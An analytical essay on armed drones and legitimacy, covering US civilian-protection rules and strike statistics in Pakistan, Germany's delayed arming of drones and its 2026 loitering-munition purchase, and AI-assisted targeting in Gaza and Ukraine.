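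Obama said that reputation was part of the reason for the 2013 rules. He told his audience that any American military action abroad "risks creating more enemies and impacts public opinion overseas". In a 2016 interview quoted in *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), he said of human rights groups that "the noise, attention, fuss probably keeps powerful officials or agencies on their toes", though he thought some of their criticism was unfair. The criticism had been building since at least 2010, when Philip Alston, the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, urged the United States to show more restraint and explain the legal basis for its strikes.

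Lushenko, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, says legitimacy also helps officials because people seldom challenge policies they consider rightful. A wish to avoid such challenges fits a rule intended to keep the drone programme going. In his speech, Obama defended drones as lawful and more precise than other aircraft, and promised to keep using them.

### Did the rule begin in 2011?

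In their book, Lushenko and Raman base the 2011 date on interviews with former officials, including John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser and later CIA director. Chapa, who criticises much else in the book, thinks the interviews settle the date. *Double Standards*, an earlier paper with Kreps, provides the statistical evidence, using the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of strikes in Pakistan to date the change to July 2011.

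The paper's totals before and after each date also allow a comparison of three periods. The figures below come from dividing its counts, which use the midpoint between the lowest and highest estimates for each strike.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilians killed per strike | Others killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 6.3 |
| July 2011 to the May 2013 speech | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
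| After the speech | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 5.4 |

Civilian deaths per strike fell by about two thirds after July 2011 and by more than four fifths after the speech, while the number of suspected militants killed per strike hardly changed. A stricter rule would produce this pattern. The table gives no reason to choose 2011 over 2013, because civilian deaths per strike fell sharply after both dates.

Raman and colleagues tested the 2011 date with regression discontinuity. This method fits one trend line to the months before a date and another to the months after, then measures the gap between the lines at that date. If nothing else changed suddenly then, the gap is the effect of the policy. They estimate that civilian deaths fell by about 12 a month. They also repeated the test with every month from October 2010 to May 2013 as the date, and the strongest result was close to July 2011.

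The estimate is uncertain. Under the most cautious test, a jump that large would appear about 7% of the time even if nothing had changed, above the usual 5% threshold. Comparing four years on either side of the date lowers the estimate to 8.5 deaths a month and doubles that probability. There was no statistically significant jump in deaths per strike.

By a rough calculation, a single attack also accounts for nearly half of the estimated fall, partly because the method gives the most weight to the months nearest the chosen date. On 17 March 2011 a drone killed around 40 people in North Waziristan, most of them tribal elders who had met to settle a dispute over a mine. Some improvement was likely after such an exceptionally bad month whether or not the rules changed.

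The same strike helps explain why officials would have changed them. Its victims included local leaders with no part in the fighting, and Pakistan's army chief publicly condemned it. In November 2011 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that American diplomats and military officers had complained that large strikes were damaging relations with Pakistan. One official told the newspaper that "the bar has been raised." After a White House review that summer, the State Department gained more influence over strikes, Pakistan received advance notice of more of them, and the CIA agreed to suspend them while Pakistani officials were visiting the United States.

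The restriction is better evidence for a legitimacy cost than the closure of Shamsi. It came months after a strike that caused outrage, officials said the reason was damage to an alliance, and its timing is close to the date that Raman and colleagues found. It also concerned how the CIA carried out strikes, not only how officials described them. However, the *Journal* did not report a near-certainty standard, so the interviews remain the main evidence that this standard began in 2011.

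Those interviews are also open to doubt, because a former official with an interest in the programme's reputation may remember its rules as older and stricter than they were. Common Dreams' *6 Months After Obama Promised to Divulge More on Drones* (2013) noted that the administration had not said when the guidelines took effect. Officials have also made disputed claims about the strikes. Brennan said in June 2011 that they had not caused a single civilian death in almost a year, but the Bureau counted at least 45 in that period. According to Reprieve, a legal charity that campaigns against the strikes, leaked documents show that the CIA had recorded at least one civilian death that April.

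Bergen (2013), of the New America Foundation, gave a third date. In Senate testimony a month before Obama's speech, he said the White House had issued a directive days after Obama took office in January 2009. The president wanted to approve any strike personally if the CIA did not have "near certainty" that it would kill no civilians. By this account, the phrase was in use before the speech, but a strike that fell short of it needed the president's approval and was not forbidden. Officials could have tightened its meaning in 2009, 2011 and 2013, which would fit the gradual fall in deaths better than any single date.

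### Targets, technology and the number of strikes

The fall in civilian deaths may have had causes other than the new standard. Bergen mentioned smaller missiles and drones that could watch a site for longer before firing. Raman and colleagues reply that better technology matters only if a rule makes crews use it to protect civilians. That is partly right, since crews could have used longer-flying drones to attack more people. But crews with better equipment would probably have avoided some civilian deaths under the old standard too, so the reply does not separate the effect of the new standard from that of the technology.

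CNA, an American military research organisation, found in *Drone Strikes in Pakistan* that about 8 percent of strikes since 2011 had harmed civilians, with a sharp drop in 2013. Bennett-Jones reports the same pattern in the Bureau's figures, in which 371 strikes before the speech killed between 416 and 953 civilians and the next 42 killed between none and six. Both sets of figures improve most in 2013 rather than 2011.

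Captured al-Qaeda letters support a different explanation, that the CIA was running out of people to kill. Raman and colleagues reject it because neither the number of strikes nor the number of militants killed jumped in July 2011. But a shortage of targets would build up slowly, and their method is designed to detect sudden changes.

Their averages also miss much of the decline, showing a fall from 5.2 strikes a month before July 2011 to 3.2 after it. They cover only 104 months of a campaign that lasted about 14 years, so they appear to leave out every month without a strike. Those months include the pauses of late 2011 and early 2014, when Pakistan's objections seem to have had an effect.

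The period after Trump relaxed the rules in 2017 is a better test of their effect. The United States carried out more than 120 strikes in Yemen that year, about three times the previous year's number, and the military reported 63 in Somalia in 2019, then a record. If the rules had been preventing many strikes in Pakistan, strikes there should have risen too, but New America counts only 13 under Trump, the last in 2018. A lack of targets therefore better explains the number of strikes in Pakistan, while the rules probably account for much of the fall in civilian deaths per strike.

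Another reason Pakistan is a poor place to measure the effect of the 2013 guidance is that the guidance did not fully apply there. In January 2015 the CIA hit a compound without knowing who was inside and killed two hostages, an American and an Italian. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that Obama had secretly exempted strikes in Pakistan from the requirement that targets pose an imminent threat to Americans. The standard for protecting civilians stayed in place, but the CIA was attacking people it had not identified, as it had before 2013.

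*Double Standards* estimates that the new standard saved 320 civilian lives in Pakistan, while the later book estimates 284. The book also claims that the standard stopped up to 6,000 Pakistanis from becoming terrorists, assuming that each civilian death creates 20. Chapa traced that ratio to a slide in a US Army presentation about insurgents in Afghanistan, which gave no source. The claim adds nothing to the disputed evidence on recruitment in North Waziristan.

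### What civilians still feared

A rule about deaths also fails to prevent other harms. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision* describes a study that used more than 12 billion mobile phone records from Yemen to compare people's movements and calls immediately before and after 74 drone strikes between January 2010 and October 2012. About 5 percent of the people near a strike fled within a day, compared with 1.7 percent after five other violent events, including a factory explosion and two bombings. More than a fifth of those who fled a strike were still away a month later. People fled even after strikes that killed no civilians.

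The researchers suggest that people feared an unseen weapon that could return without warning. This fear would explain why Yemenis remained hostile to American policy in periods when stricter rules reduced civilian deaths. In a 2018 poll, 93 percent of Yemenis said American foreign policy was bad for their country. The poll is weak evidence about drones, because the United States was then also supporting a Saudi-led bombing campaign in Yemen. The displacement figures are much stronger evidence, and they suggest that a government could meet the near-certainty standard in every strike and still anger the people living under its drones.

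The standard also did not always prevent deaths. In December 2013, less than seven months after Obama's speech, a strike hit a wedding procession in Yemen and killed about a dozen people. Yemen's parliament voted to ban drone strikes, but the vote was not binding, and the strikes continued with the Yemeni president's consent.

### How quickly the rules changed back

Obama made his rules by presidential order, so any later president could replace them without asking Congress.

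| Year and president | Who could be a target | Who approved | Protection of civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013, Obama | People who posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans | Senior officials in Washington, and the president if they disagreed | Near certainty that none would die |
| 2017, Trump | Any member of a group covered by a country plan | Commanders and agencies, within that plan | Near certainty, with exceptions |
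| 2022, Biden | Named people who posed such a threat | The president | Near certainty restored |
| 2025, Trump | A wider range of people | Commanders | Less restrictive than in 2022 |

Within weeks of taking office in 2017, Trump exempted parts of Yemen and Somalia from Obama's guidance by declaring them areas of active hostilities. He replaced the guidance that autumn. The new document kept the words "near certainty", but officials under President Joe Biden later found that some country plans applied the standard only to women and children and gave civilian men less protection. In 2019 Trump also cancelled a requirement to publish an annual count of civilian deaths outside war zones. People abroad who had welcomed the 2013 rule would have found it hard to tell that it had changed.

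Biden required White House approval for such strikes from his first days in office and issued his own rules in October 2022. Those rules made an exception for strikes in defence of partner forces, which covered most American strikes in Somalia. In August 2021, an American drone in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had mistaken for militants. The near-certainty standard did not apply because the strike took place under the looser rules for a war zone. Lushenko credits Biden with taking more care after the Kabul strike to explain how the military tried to avoid civilian deaths.

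In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, Hegseth let commanders order strikes outside war zones without White House approval and target a wider range of people. That September, three days after the first boat strike, he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". He was presenting the absence of limits as a virtue, whereas Obama had justified his limits partly by their effect on foreign opinion.

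Partner states had done little to make the earlier restraint last. Pakistan, Italy and the British intelligence agencies could refuse bases or information, and they sometimes changed where a drone took off or delayed the next strike. None of them had a treaty or formal agreement that obliged the United States to keep the near-certainty standard, so removing it broke no promise to them. Every version of the rules was self-imposed, although survey respondents had given more credit for strikes that allies approved than for limits that a country set for itself.

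The effect is clearest in Somalia, whose government welcomes American strikes on the militant group al-Shabaab and so imposes no political penalty for them. The American military carried out about ten strikes there in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. The Irregular Warfare Initiative had counted 46 for 2026 when it published its article, a pace that would set another record.

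## Germany's late decision to arm drones, and how fast other states adopted them

The American rules governed drones that the United States already owned in large numbers, whereas German politicians argued for ten years about whether their country should have armed drones at all. Germany had a willing seller and could afford the missiles, and soldiers kept telling politicians that they wanted armed drones. Germany is therefore one of the best cases for seeing how disapproval can delay a weapon that works.

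### From the first request to the missiles

Germany's armed forces, the Bundeswehr, have flown unarmed drones since the 1970s. According to *The Latecomer*, a late 2020 commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, Defence Minister Thomas de Maizière called for armed drones in 2012. His successor, Ursula von der Leyen, did so again in 2014. She wanted to lease the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that can carry missiles, until European companies had built their own.

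The ministry chose the Heron TP in 2016. After a court dispute over the tender, the Bundestag, the German parliament, approved the lease only in June 2018. Leasing five drones for nine years cost about €1 billion, including a base in Israel and a first deployment. The agreement restricted the Bundeswehr to unarmed reconnaissance, according to Shephard Media's *Germany bites the bullet and arms Heron TPs*. Chancellor Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats (CDU) wanted missiles, but their junior coalition partner, the Social Democrats (SPD), did not want to decide yet. In their coalition agreement of March 2018, the parties had postponed the decision until the Bundestag had examined the legal and ethical issues.

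Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, the third defence minister to press for armed drones, raised the subject again in late 2019 after visiting German troops in Kunduz, Afghanistan. During 2020 her ministry held public discussions, partly because the SPD had asked for them, and published draft rules for using armed drones. By October the SPD seemed ready to agree, and the ministry prepared a contract for the missiles.

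In December 2020 the SPD's leaders refused to support arming Germany's drones. Norbert Walter-Borjans, a co-chair of the party, said that the Bundestag had not debated the matter enough and that only a thin line separated defending soldiers from "killing with a joystick". The finance ministry, under the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz, did not send the purchase request to the parliamentary committees. The SPD's defence spokesman, Fritz Felgentreu, had supported the purchase and resigned in protest.

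The SPD won the election of September 2021, and Scholz became chancellor in a coalition with the Greens and the liberal Free Democrats (FDP). In their coalition agreement that November, the three parties accepted that armed drones could help protect soldiers abroad and promised to allow them under binding conditions before the next election. Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 6 April the Bundestag's budget committee approved €152.6 million for 140 missiles, 60 of them for training.

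The governing parties had accepted armed drones three months before the invasion, which may have hurried the committee's vote. Shephard Media presents the vote as a sign of how the invasion had changed German attitudes, but the Heron TP is a poor weapon against Russia. Anja Dahlmann, the drone specialist who later worked on the four-country experiment about autonomous weapons, told the broadcaster DW that an enemy with air defences would quickly shoot down such slow aircraft. The Bundeswehr's statement on the day, which Jennings (2022) quotes, mentioned only the protection of soldiers on missions abroad. German troops had already left Afghanistan, so the missiles came too late for the mission that had led Kramp-Karrenbauer to argue for arming drones.

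### What the parties argued about

Supporters of arming Germany's drones argued mainly that it would protect soldiers. DW's *No armed drones for the German army* (2020) describes hearings at which soldiers told of watching attacks on German camps and patrols through an unarmed drone's camera. To strike back, they had to call in fighter jets and wait. The head of the soldiers' association said this left drone crews "condemned to be observers". The CDU called it immoral to withhold a technology that could save German lives, and the FDP and the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) also wanted armed drones.

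Opponents, mainly the Greens and the Left party, usually began with the American use of armed drones. Many Germans associated the weapons with the targeted killing of suspects in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia, and the Yemeni relatives' lawsuit over the Ramstein air base kept that association in the news. Critics cited the civilian deaths in American strikes as a reason to doubt that drones were precise. They feared that distant crews would become indifferent to killing, that politicians would send forces abroad more readily, and that allies might press Germany to take on more dangerous missions. Some called armed drones a first step towards autonomous weapons.

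The ministry wrote its draft rules to answer these fears. Crews would work from camps in the country where the troops were deployed, not from a base thousands of miles away. The rules would forbid targeted killing and require the Bundestag to authorise armed drones separately for each mission. Germany would adopt armed drones like America's but promise not to copy the American campaign, which is the trade shown in the first section's table.

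The draft rules did not persuade the SPD's leaders to support arming drones in December 2020. Germany approved the missiles in April 2022, after an election and a change of coalition, under conditions that closely resembled that draft.

### Electioneering and low casualties

That sequence supports the most common rival explanation, that the SPD was campaigning. Dempsey (2021), in *Why Germany's Soldiers Are Denied Armed Drones*, written for the think tank Carnegie Europe, points out that the party was doing badly in the polls before the 2021 election and had also opposed armed drones before the 2013 election. She thinks its leaders wanted to stop voters from drifting to the Left party and were pandering to anti-American feeling, though she says the leadership really was moving to the left. The SPD also approved money in the same budget season for the Eurodrone, a European aircraft that Germany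 can also arm, which suggests that its opposition was tactical.

Electioneering is compatible with a legitimacy cost, however, because a party can win votes by opposing armed drones only if some voters think them wrong. Dempsey describes an SPD afraid of losing such voters, which is the most ordinary kind of legitimacy cost. Her explanation would be a competing one if the SPD had traded its consent for something unrelated, such as a pension reform, but no such bargain appears in any of these accounts. Campaigning also does not easily explain the 2018 lease of unarmed drones, which the parties agreed to when the next election was three years away.

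The SPD's leaders may have overestimated the penalty from voters for arming drones. In the 2022 survey by Alparone and colleagues, Germans rated a drone strike no worse than a raid by paratroopers. But the leaders were probably worried about a smaller group, the left-wing voters who could switch to another party.

The other explanation is that Germany had little need of the weapon. Dempsey counts 54 German soldiers killed in Afghanistan since 2003, but critics at the hearings said none had died in an attack since 2014. Germany mostly sent trainers and surveillance teams to multinational missions, and Dahlmann thought five drones, perhaps spread over several missions, were too few to make much difference. If she was right, the SPD was turning down only a modest benefit.

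Low military need and public disapproval probably combined to delay Germany's decision. When few soldiers are dying, arming drones adds little military benefit, and even a mild objection can hold up a purchase for years. Price mattered much less, since the missiles cost about 15 percent as much as the lease the Bundestag had already approved.

### Loitering munitions in 2026

Germany's next decision, on loitering munitions, took months. The defence ministry decided to acquire them in the spring of 2025, while the CDU and the SPD were negotiating a new coalition. Marischka, writing for the anti-militarist research group IMI, objected that the ministry had acted without parliament. The Bundeswehr's highest-ranking officer said that, because of the threat, he wanted troops to fire the weapons that year.

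On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved about €540 million for the German military's first orders of one-way attack drones, split equally between two German start-ups, Helsing for its HX-2 and Stark Defence for its Virtus. The brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania is to receive them first. *Bundestag approves kamikaze drones* (2026), a dpa news agency report, puts the planned total in the tens of thousands. The SPD voted in favour. Andreas Schwarz, its defence specialist on the committee, explained the party's change of position in Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one-way attack drones* (2026): "We have to adapt to the realities that exist in the world."

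These weapons rely more on software than the Heron TP does. They use AI to propose targets from their own sensor data, and an operator at a safe distance decides whether to attack. Critics had warned in 2020 that armed drones would lead towards autonomous weapons. The weapons of 2026 were a step in that direction, but they caused much less argument than arming drones had.

The Bundestag's budget committee capped each contract at €1 billion and required the ministry to seek new approval for anything more, according to Table.Media's *Bundestag’s Budget Committee approves combat drone procurement and sets contract limits* (2026). The ministry had planned a framework worth €4.3 billion, with up to €1.46 billion for Helsing and up to €2.86 billion for Stark, according to Arab News' *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026).

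The cap reflected concerns about money and performance. The trade site DroneXL, drawing on Reuters, quotes the lawmakers' proposal, in which they warned of "billions in de facto budget commitments" without parliamentary control. The left-wing newspaper junge Welt gives a second reason, that drones can become obsolete within months as defences improve. By DroneXL's account, the Virtus missed its target in all four attempts during trials in October 2025. The HX-2 completed its 17 German test flights successfully, but according to a briefing from Kyiv, its hit rate in Ukraine fell as low as 36 percent when Russia jammed it, a figure Helsing disputes. The committee therefore demanded regular reports and a right to cancel if a weapon failed its tests.

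The one dispute over legitimacy concerned Peter Thiel, the American billionaire who co-founded Palantir, backs Donald Trump and owns a small stake in Stark. A Green member of parliament said that Thiel openly rejected democracy and that the government could not explain how much influence he had over the company. The defence minister, Boris Pistorius, replied that Thiel's share was below 10 percent and gave him no say in operations. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* interprets the cap as partly an answer to this worry. That is possible, but the lawmakers' proposal did not mention Thiel.

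Autonomy hardly came up in public. Connor and Shelton (2026), in *Germany news*, report that the Greens and the Left criticised the deal mainly because of Thiel. Just before the vote, IMI (2026) complained that politicians were barely discussing a turning point in weaponry and had set no ethical criteria for the weapons' use, although such criteria had been central to the debate of 2020 and 2021. The group said the public argument was about whether the drones worked. IMI campaigns against rearmament and had reason to want more debate, but the news reports support its account. The budget committee meets in private, so its members may still have raised autonomy there.

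Three weeks after the vote, the AfD submitted written questions to the government about rules for AI, drones and loitering munitions. In the questions, titled *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie*, Otten, Hemmelgarn and colleagues (2026) referred to the international talks on autonomous weapons. By then parliament had used its best opportunity to attach conditions about human control to the purchase.

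The programme has since moved quickly. In September 2026 the Bundeswehr reportedly finished its first tests with live warheads, and Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen's *Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* (2026) reported that deliveries would begin soon. hartpunkt's *Loitering Munition* (2026) reports that the military expects at least a quarter of the weapons to hit their targets in combat. Approving missiles for the Heron TP has also become routine. In November the Bundestag's budget committee cleared weapons for it in a batch of six projects that included field hospitals, according to Großwald's *Bundestag Budget Committee Clears Six Bundeswehr Projects Worth Nearly EUR 1.5 Billion* (2026).

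Several things changed between 2020 and 2026, and Germany's history alone is not enough to separate their effects. The war in Ukraine raised the military value of small attack drones, and by 2026 Germany was preparing to defend Lithuania against Russia. A drone that dives into a Russian tank in Lithuania is also very different from one that fires a missile at a suspect in Waziristan. If Germans objected in 2020 mainly to how the United States used drones, their objection hardly applied to the new weapon.

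### Armed drones in other countries

Other states acquired armed drones earlier, mostly without such a debate. In the *Foreign Affairs* article "China Has Made Drone Warfare Global", Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann (2020) counted three countries with armed drones before 2011 (the United States, Britain and Israel) and eighteen more that had obtained them by the end of 2019.

Political scientists have used such counts to study why some states acquire drones sooner than others. In *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data on the spread of drones and tested whether it could be explained by states' interest in having them or their capacity to get them. Countries with territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, and technological capacity strongly predicted which countries obtained the most sophisticated models. Democracies and autocracies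 were both more likely to develop armed drone programmes than regimes that mix features of the two.

This pattern fits poorly with the idea that public disapproval slows adoption. If disapproval did slow adoption, democracies should lag behind autocracies, because voters can punish a democratic government more easily than subjects can punish a dictator. Fuhrmann and Horowitz instead suggest that each type of government has its own incentive to acquire drones. One obvious incentive for a democratic government is that drones spare soldiers whose deaths would lose it votes.

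*Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) examined which countries pursued armed drones and which obtained them between 1994 and 2019. Whether a country was a democracy made no significant difference from 1994 to 2010, but from 2011 to 2019 non-democracies were significantly more likely to do both. In the *Foreign Affairs* article, the researchers put the gap in acquisition at more than eight to one.

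Majalla's reprint, *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*, attributes the change to China, which began exporting armed drones in this period. Eleven of the 18 new owners bought from China, and nine of those eleven were not democracies when they first acquired the weapons. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years.

American restraint on drone exports came largely from the Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary 1987 agreement whose members generally avoid exporting anything that can carry more than 500 kilograms further than 300 kilometres. Governments wrote it to stop the spread of missiles for weapons of mass destruction, but it also covered large drones. China never formally joined, and says its export models fall just below the limits. China also asks little about how buyers will use the drones, whereas American rules from 2015 required buyers to respect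 international law and not to use drones unlawfully against their own people.

The United States limited its drone sales partly because of how buyers might behave, and the main result was that buyers went to China. The Trump administration loosened the American interpretation of the 1987 agreement in July 2020, and Turkey has since become a large seller. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, recorded 294 transfers of armed and unarmed military drones between 2001 and 2023. Israel accounted for the most, and five countries together accounted for 94 percent.

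Chinese supply is a good explanation for the gap after 2011, but growing unease among democratic publics could have opened a similar gap at the same time, since criticism of American drone strikes peaked between about 2010 and 2013. The result for the earlier years is weaker than it sounds because only three states owned armed drones then, which leaves few cases for a statistical test. Regime type is also a crude measure of public opinion. Germany and Britain are both democracies, but Britain had armed drones more than a decade before Germany did.

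Horowitz and colleagues also found that states seeking higher international status were more likely to pursue armed drones. Some audiences may reward these governments for owning armed drones, in which case adoption would increase their legitimacy.

### How long the objections delayed Germany

Germany's delay in arming drones is easier to interpret than the cross-national data because a lack of suppliers does not explain it. Israel was ready to provide both the drone and its missile, and the German defense ministry had picked the missile by 2018. The length of the delay depends on the starting date used.

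| Starting point | Time until the vote of April 2022 | What else was going on |
|---|---|---|
| A minister first calls for armed drones, 2012 | about 10 years | No model chosen until 2016, then a dispute over the tender |
| The Bundestag approves an unarmed lease, June 2018 | 3 years 10 months | Low casualties, and a promised review of law and ethics |
| The SPD refuses the missiles, December 2020 | 1 year 4 months | An election campaign |

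The best estimate of how long legitimacy concerns delayed Germany's arming of drones is about four years, counted from 2018. That year the Bundestag funded a drone that could carry missiles but left them out, because the coalition had committed in writing to settling the legal and ethical questions first. Ten years is the upper limit, since Germany had not decided which drone it wanted for the first four of them. The lower limit is the 16 months after December 2020, but only if the refusal to arm the drones that month reflected the disapproval of some voters.

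The delay in having a usable weapon was probably shorter than the delay in ordering one. The five drones were due only in 2021, so missiles bought in 2018 would have had no drones to carry them for more than two years. If making the missiles and training the crews took two years, an order in June 2018 would have been ready before the drones arrived, and an order in April 2022 would have been ready in April 2024, about three years after them. The gap would be a little over one year if no preparation were needed, and would approach four years if preparation took very long.

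These figures assume that Germany would have armed the drones at once if nobody had objected. That is doubtful, because German soldiers were seldom under attack and the government might have taken its time even without critics. France, the natural comparison, had armed drones by the end of 2019, at least two years before the German vote. But France had a stronger need for them, since it was fighting in the Sahel while Germany mostly did training and surveillance. It also had a supply problem that Germany did not, since it had needed American permission to deploy its armed Reapers.

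The estimate could also be too low. According to RUSI, the Bundeswehr had wanted armed drones for some time before a minister publicly asked for them. If earlier ministers kept quiet because they expected a refusal, the delay began before 2012 and has no clear start date.

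## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

In November 2024 Germany's defence minister confirmed that Germany was sending Ukraine 4,000 attack drones with AI guidance from Helsing, whose HX-2 drone the Bundestag later bought. In August 2025 Germany stopped approving exports to Israel of military equipment that could be used in Gaza. Israel's army was by then well known for using software to propose targets, but Chancellor Friedrich Merz did not mention the software when he announced the halt.

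Respondents to the survey by Jungherr and colleagues objected little to software that proposes targets. Militaries have used such software in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran, and air strikes in Gaza and Iran killed many civilians. If a government loses arms supplies, allies or votes during such a war, the people withdrawing support may be objecting to the software, the deaths or the war itself. Objections to the war itself give other governments little reason to avoid the software.

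### Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli army publicised its first system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), in November 2023, when its website described a "target factory" that used the software. The army says Gospel searches intelligence and recommends targets, and a human analyst then makes a separate identification that should match the machine's. Gospel mostly proposes buildings. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that operators reviewed Gospel's proposals very quickly. The magazine also reported that before the war, the air force ran out of targets of military value when it hit 100 to 200 a day for long enough. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), an analysis by a group that records civilian harm, puts the average in the first weeks of the war in Gaza at about 478 targets a day.

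In April 2024, +972 described a second system, Lavender, based on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 men. The officers said the army approved its use after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent correct. After that, an officer might spend 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army often bombed these men at home, and for a junior militant it would accept the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians.

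The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must check independently that each target is lawful. In both accounts, software sorts personal data and a person gives approval. They differ on how much that person checked, which is the main issue for human control. No outsider has been able to inspect the records.

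If the officers are right, the software's mistakes endangered fewer people than the rule on bystanders did. In attacks on 100 listed men at home, 90 percent accuracy would mean that ten were the wrong men. The rule would have allowed up to 1,500 or 2,000 other deaths, whether or not the software was right about the men. The actual number of deaths per strike was far lower, but people set the limit, and the army could have set the same one for a list that analysts had compiled by hand. Lavender mattered because it supplied enough names to apply the rule thousands of times.

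### What Israel lost over Gaza

The Israeli public imposed no legitimacy cost early in the war. In a Tel Aviv University poll from late October 2023, about 58 percent of Jewish Israelis thought the army was using too little firepower in Gaza, and about 2 percent thought it was using too much.

In April 2024 the United States pressed Israel over harm to civilians rather than its use of AI targeting. On 1 April an Israeli drone crew attacked three cars and killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, whom officers had mistaken for militants. The Lavender article appeared two days later. On 4 April President Joe Biden told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu that American policy would depend on what Israel did to protect civilians and aid workers, and that night Israel agreed to open a border crossing and a port to aid. The White House tied the warning to the aid workers' deaths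 and to hunger in Gaza. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, did criticise Lavender, objecting to leaving life-and-death decisions to "the cold calculation of algorithms", but he had no military support to withhold from Israel.

Three of Israel's suppliers later held back weapons.

| Date | Government | What it withheld | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | United States | A shipment of heavy bombs | Danger to civilians crowded into Rafah |
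| September 2024 | United Kingdom | About 30 of 350 export licences | Limits on aid and treatment of detainees |
| August 2025 | Germany | Equipment that could serve in Gaza | Israel's plan to take over Gaza City |

The British decision is the most informative because the government published its reasoning. It had examined how Israel chose and attacked its targets, where Lavender would be relevant, and said it could not reach a firm judgement. The American decision concerned a particular weapon, but this was a 2,000-pound bomb, not targeting software. Merz's government lifted Germany's halt in November 2025, after about three and a half months, citing the previous month's ceasefire. Israel had not given up any software to get the halt lifted.

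Governments may have left AI out of these statements because a minister who condemned Gospel would invite questions at home. The United States, Britain and Germany are all buying software for similar purposes. Their silence therefore doesn't prove that AI played no part in their thinking. The penalty most closely connected with technology came from Microsoft, which withdrew some services from an Israeli intelligence unit in September 2025 over mass surveillance of phone calls.

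The publicity did not slow Israel's use of AI targeting tools. In September 2024, five months after the Lavender article, the army said it had hit 1,600 targets in Lebanon in 24 hours, more than three times the daily average Airwars calculated for Gaza. In January 2025 the defence ministry set up an administration for AI and autonomy.

### Ukraine: drones that finish the flight by themselves

The typical attack drone in Ukraine is a small quadcopter that a pilot flies by watching its video feed. The pilot often loses the picture just before impact because the drone drops behind trees or buildings, or a jammer near the target drowns out the radio signal. Engineers on both sides have responded by adding terminal guidance. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and a small computer on the drone tracks it from frame to frame and steers towards it for the last few hundred metres.

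A person still chooses the target, so such a drone is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition. The computer takes over only once the pilot can no longer guide the drone, and by then the pilot cannot call off the attack either. Kateryna Bondar, who studies Ukraine's military AI at CSIS, reported in 2025 that drones with autonomous guidance hit their targets 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for drones under manual control. At those rates a unit needs one or two drones to destroy a target instead of five to ten.

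Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) reports that both sides in the war in Ukraine also use AI to process data and select targets. Ukraine's defence ministry said in 2024 that one of its programs was picking out 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week in video from drones and cameras.

Ukrainians have donated their own money for drones. In June 2022 a charity run by the television presenter Serhiy Prytula raised about 600 million hryvnias ($20 million) in three days to buy Turkish Bayraktar armed drones. The manufacturer then gave Ukraine the aircraft, and the charity spent the money on satellite images. A few weeks earlier, Lithuanians had collected about €5 million for a Bayraktar, also within days. That spring, the Bundestag finally approved missiles for the Heron TP.

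In the first section's inequality, donors lower the money cost of a weapon. A government that buys what its people are raising money for probably also gains approval, which makes the legitimacy cost negative. Donations are evidence of support, which is different from legitimacy, but people seldom give money publicly for something they think is shameful.

The best evidence on Ukrainian opinion comes from a July 2022 experiment by the political scientists Janina Dill, Marnie Howlett and Carl Müller-Crepon. They asked 1,160 Ukrainians to choose between pairs of war strategies that differed in the territory Ukraine would keep, its political independence, the expected deaths and the risk of a nuclear strike. Respondents strongly preferred strategies that kept Ukraine independent and its territory intact, even when these meant many more deaths. The experiment did not mention drones or AI, but people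 who accept such losses among their own soldiers and civilians are unlikely to reject a drone because a computer steers it for the last few seconds.

### Does defending against an invasion make the weapon legitimate?

The German drones and the Lithuanian and Ukrainian donations suggest that audiences judge AI guidance leniently when a country under attack uses it. Russia uses much the same drones, which allows a comparison. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone crews around the city of Kherson had committed murder as a crime against humanity. The crews had hunted pedestrians, cyclists and ambulances, and killed almost 150 civilians. The pilots could see through their cameras whom they were chasing, so more human control would not have saved the victims.

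This does not isolate the effect of the cause each army is fighting for, because the two armies also kill different people. Ukraine's small drones mostly hit soldiers and vehicles near the front. In a UN count of civilians killed or injured by short-range drones up to April 2025, about nine in ten were in territory that Ukraine held. An outsider could condemn Russia's drone crews and approve of Ukraine's based only on their victims, without caring who started the war.

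An episode from August 2022 is a better test because it concerned danger to civilians, although it did not involve drones. Amnesty International accused Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by basing themselves in schools and hospitals. The accusation did almost no harm to Ukraine and much more to Amnesty. The head of Amnesty's Ukrainian office resigned, while Western governments kept sending Ukraine weapons. A just cause therefore seems to protect a government from some criticism over harm to civilians, at least while that harm is modest.

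In April 2022 the Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones, suspended sales in both Russia and Ukraine because it did not want its products used in combat. Both armies kept buying DJI drones through intermediaries, and Ukraine built up its own drone industry.

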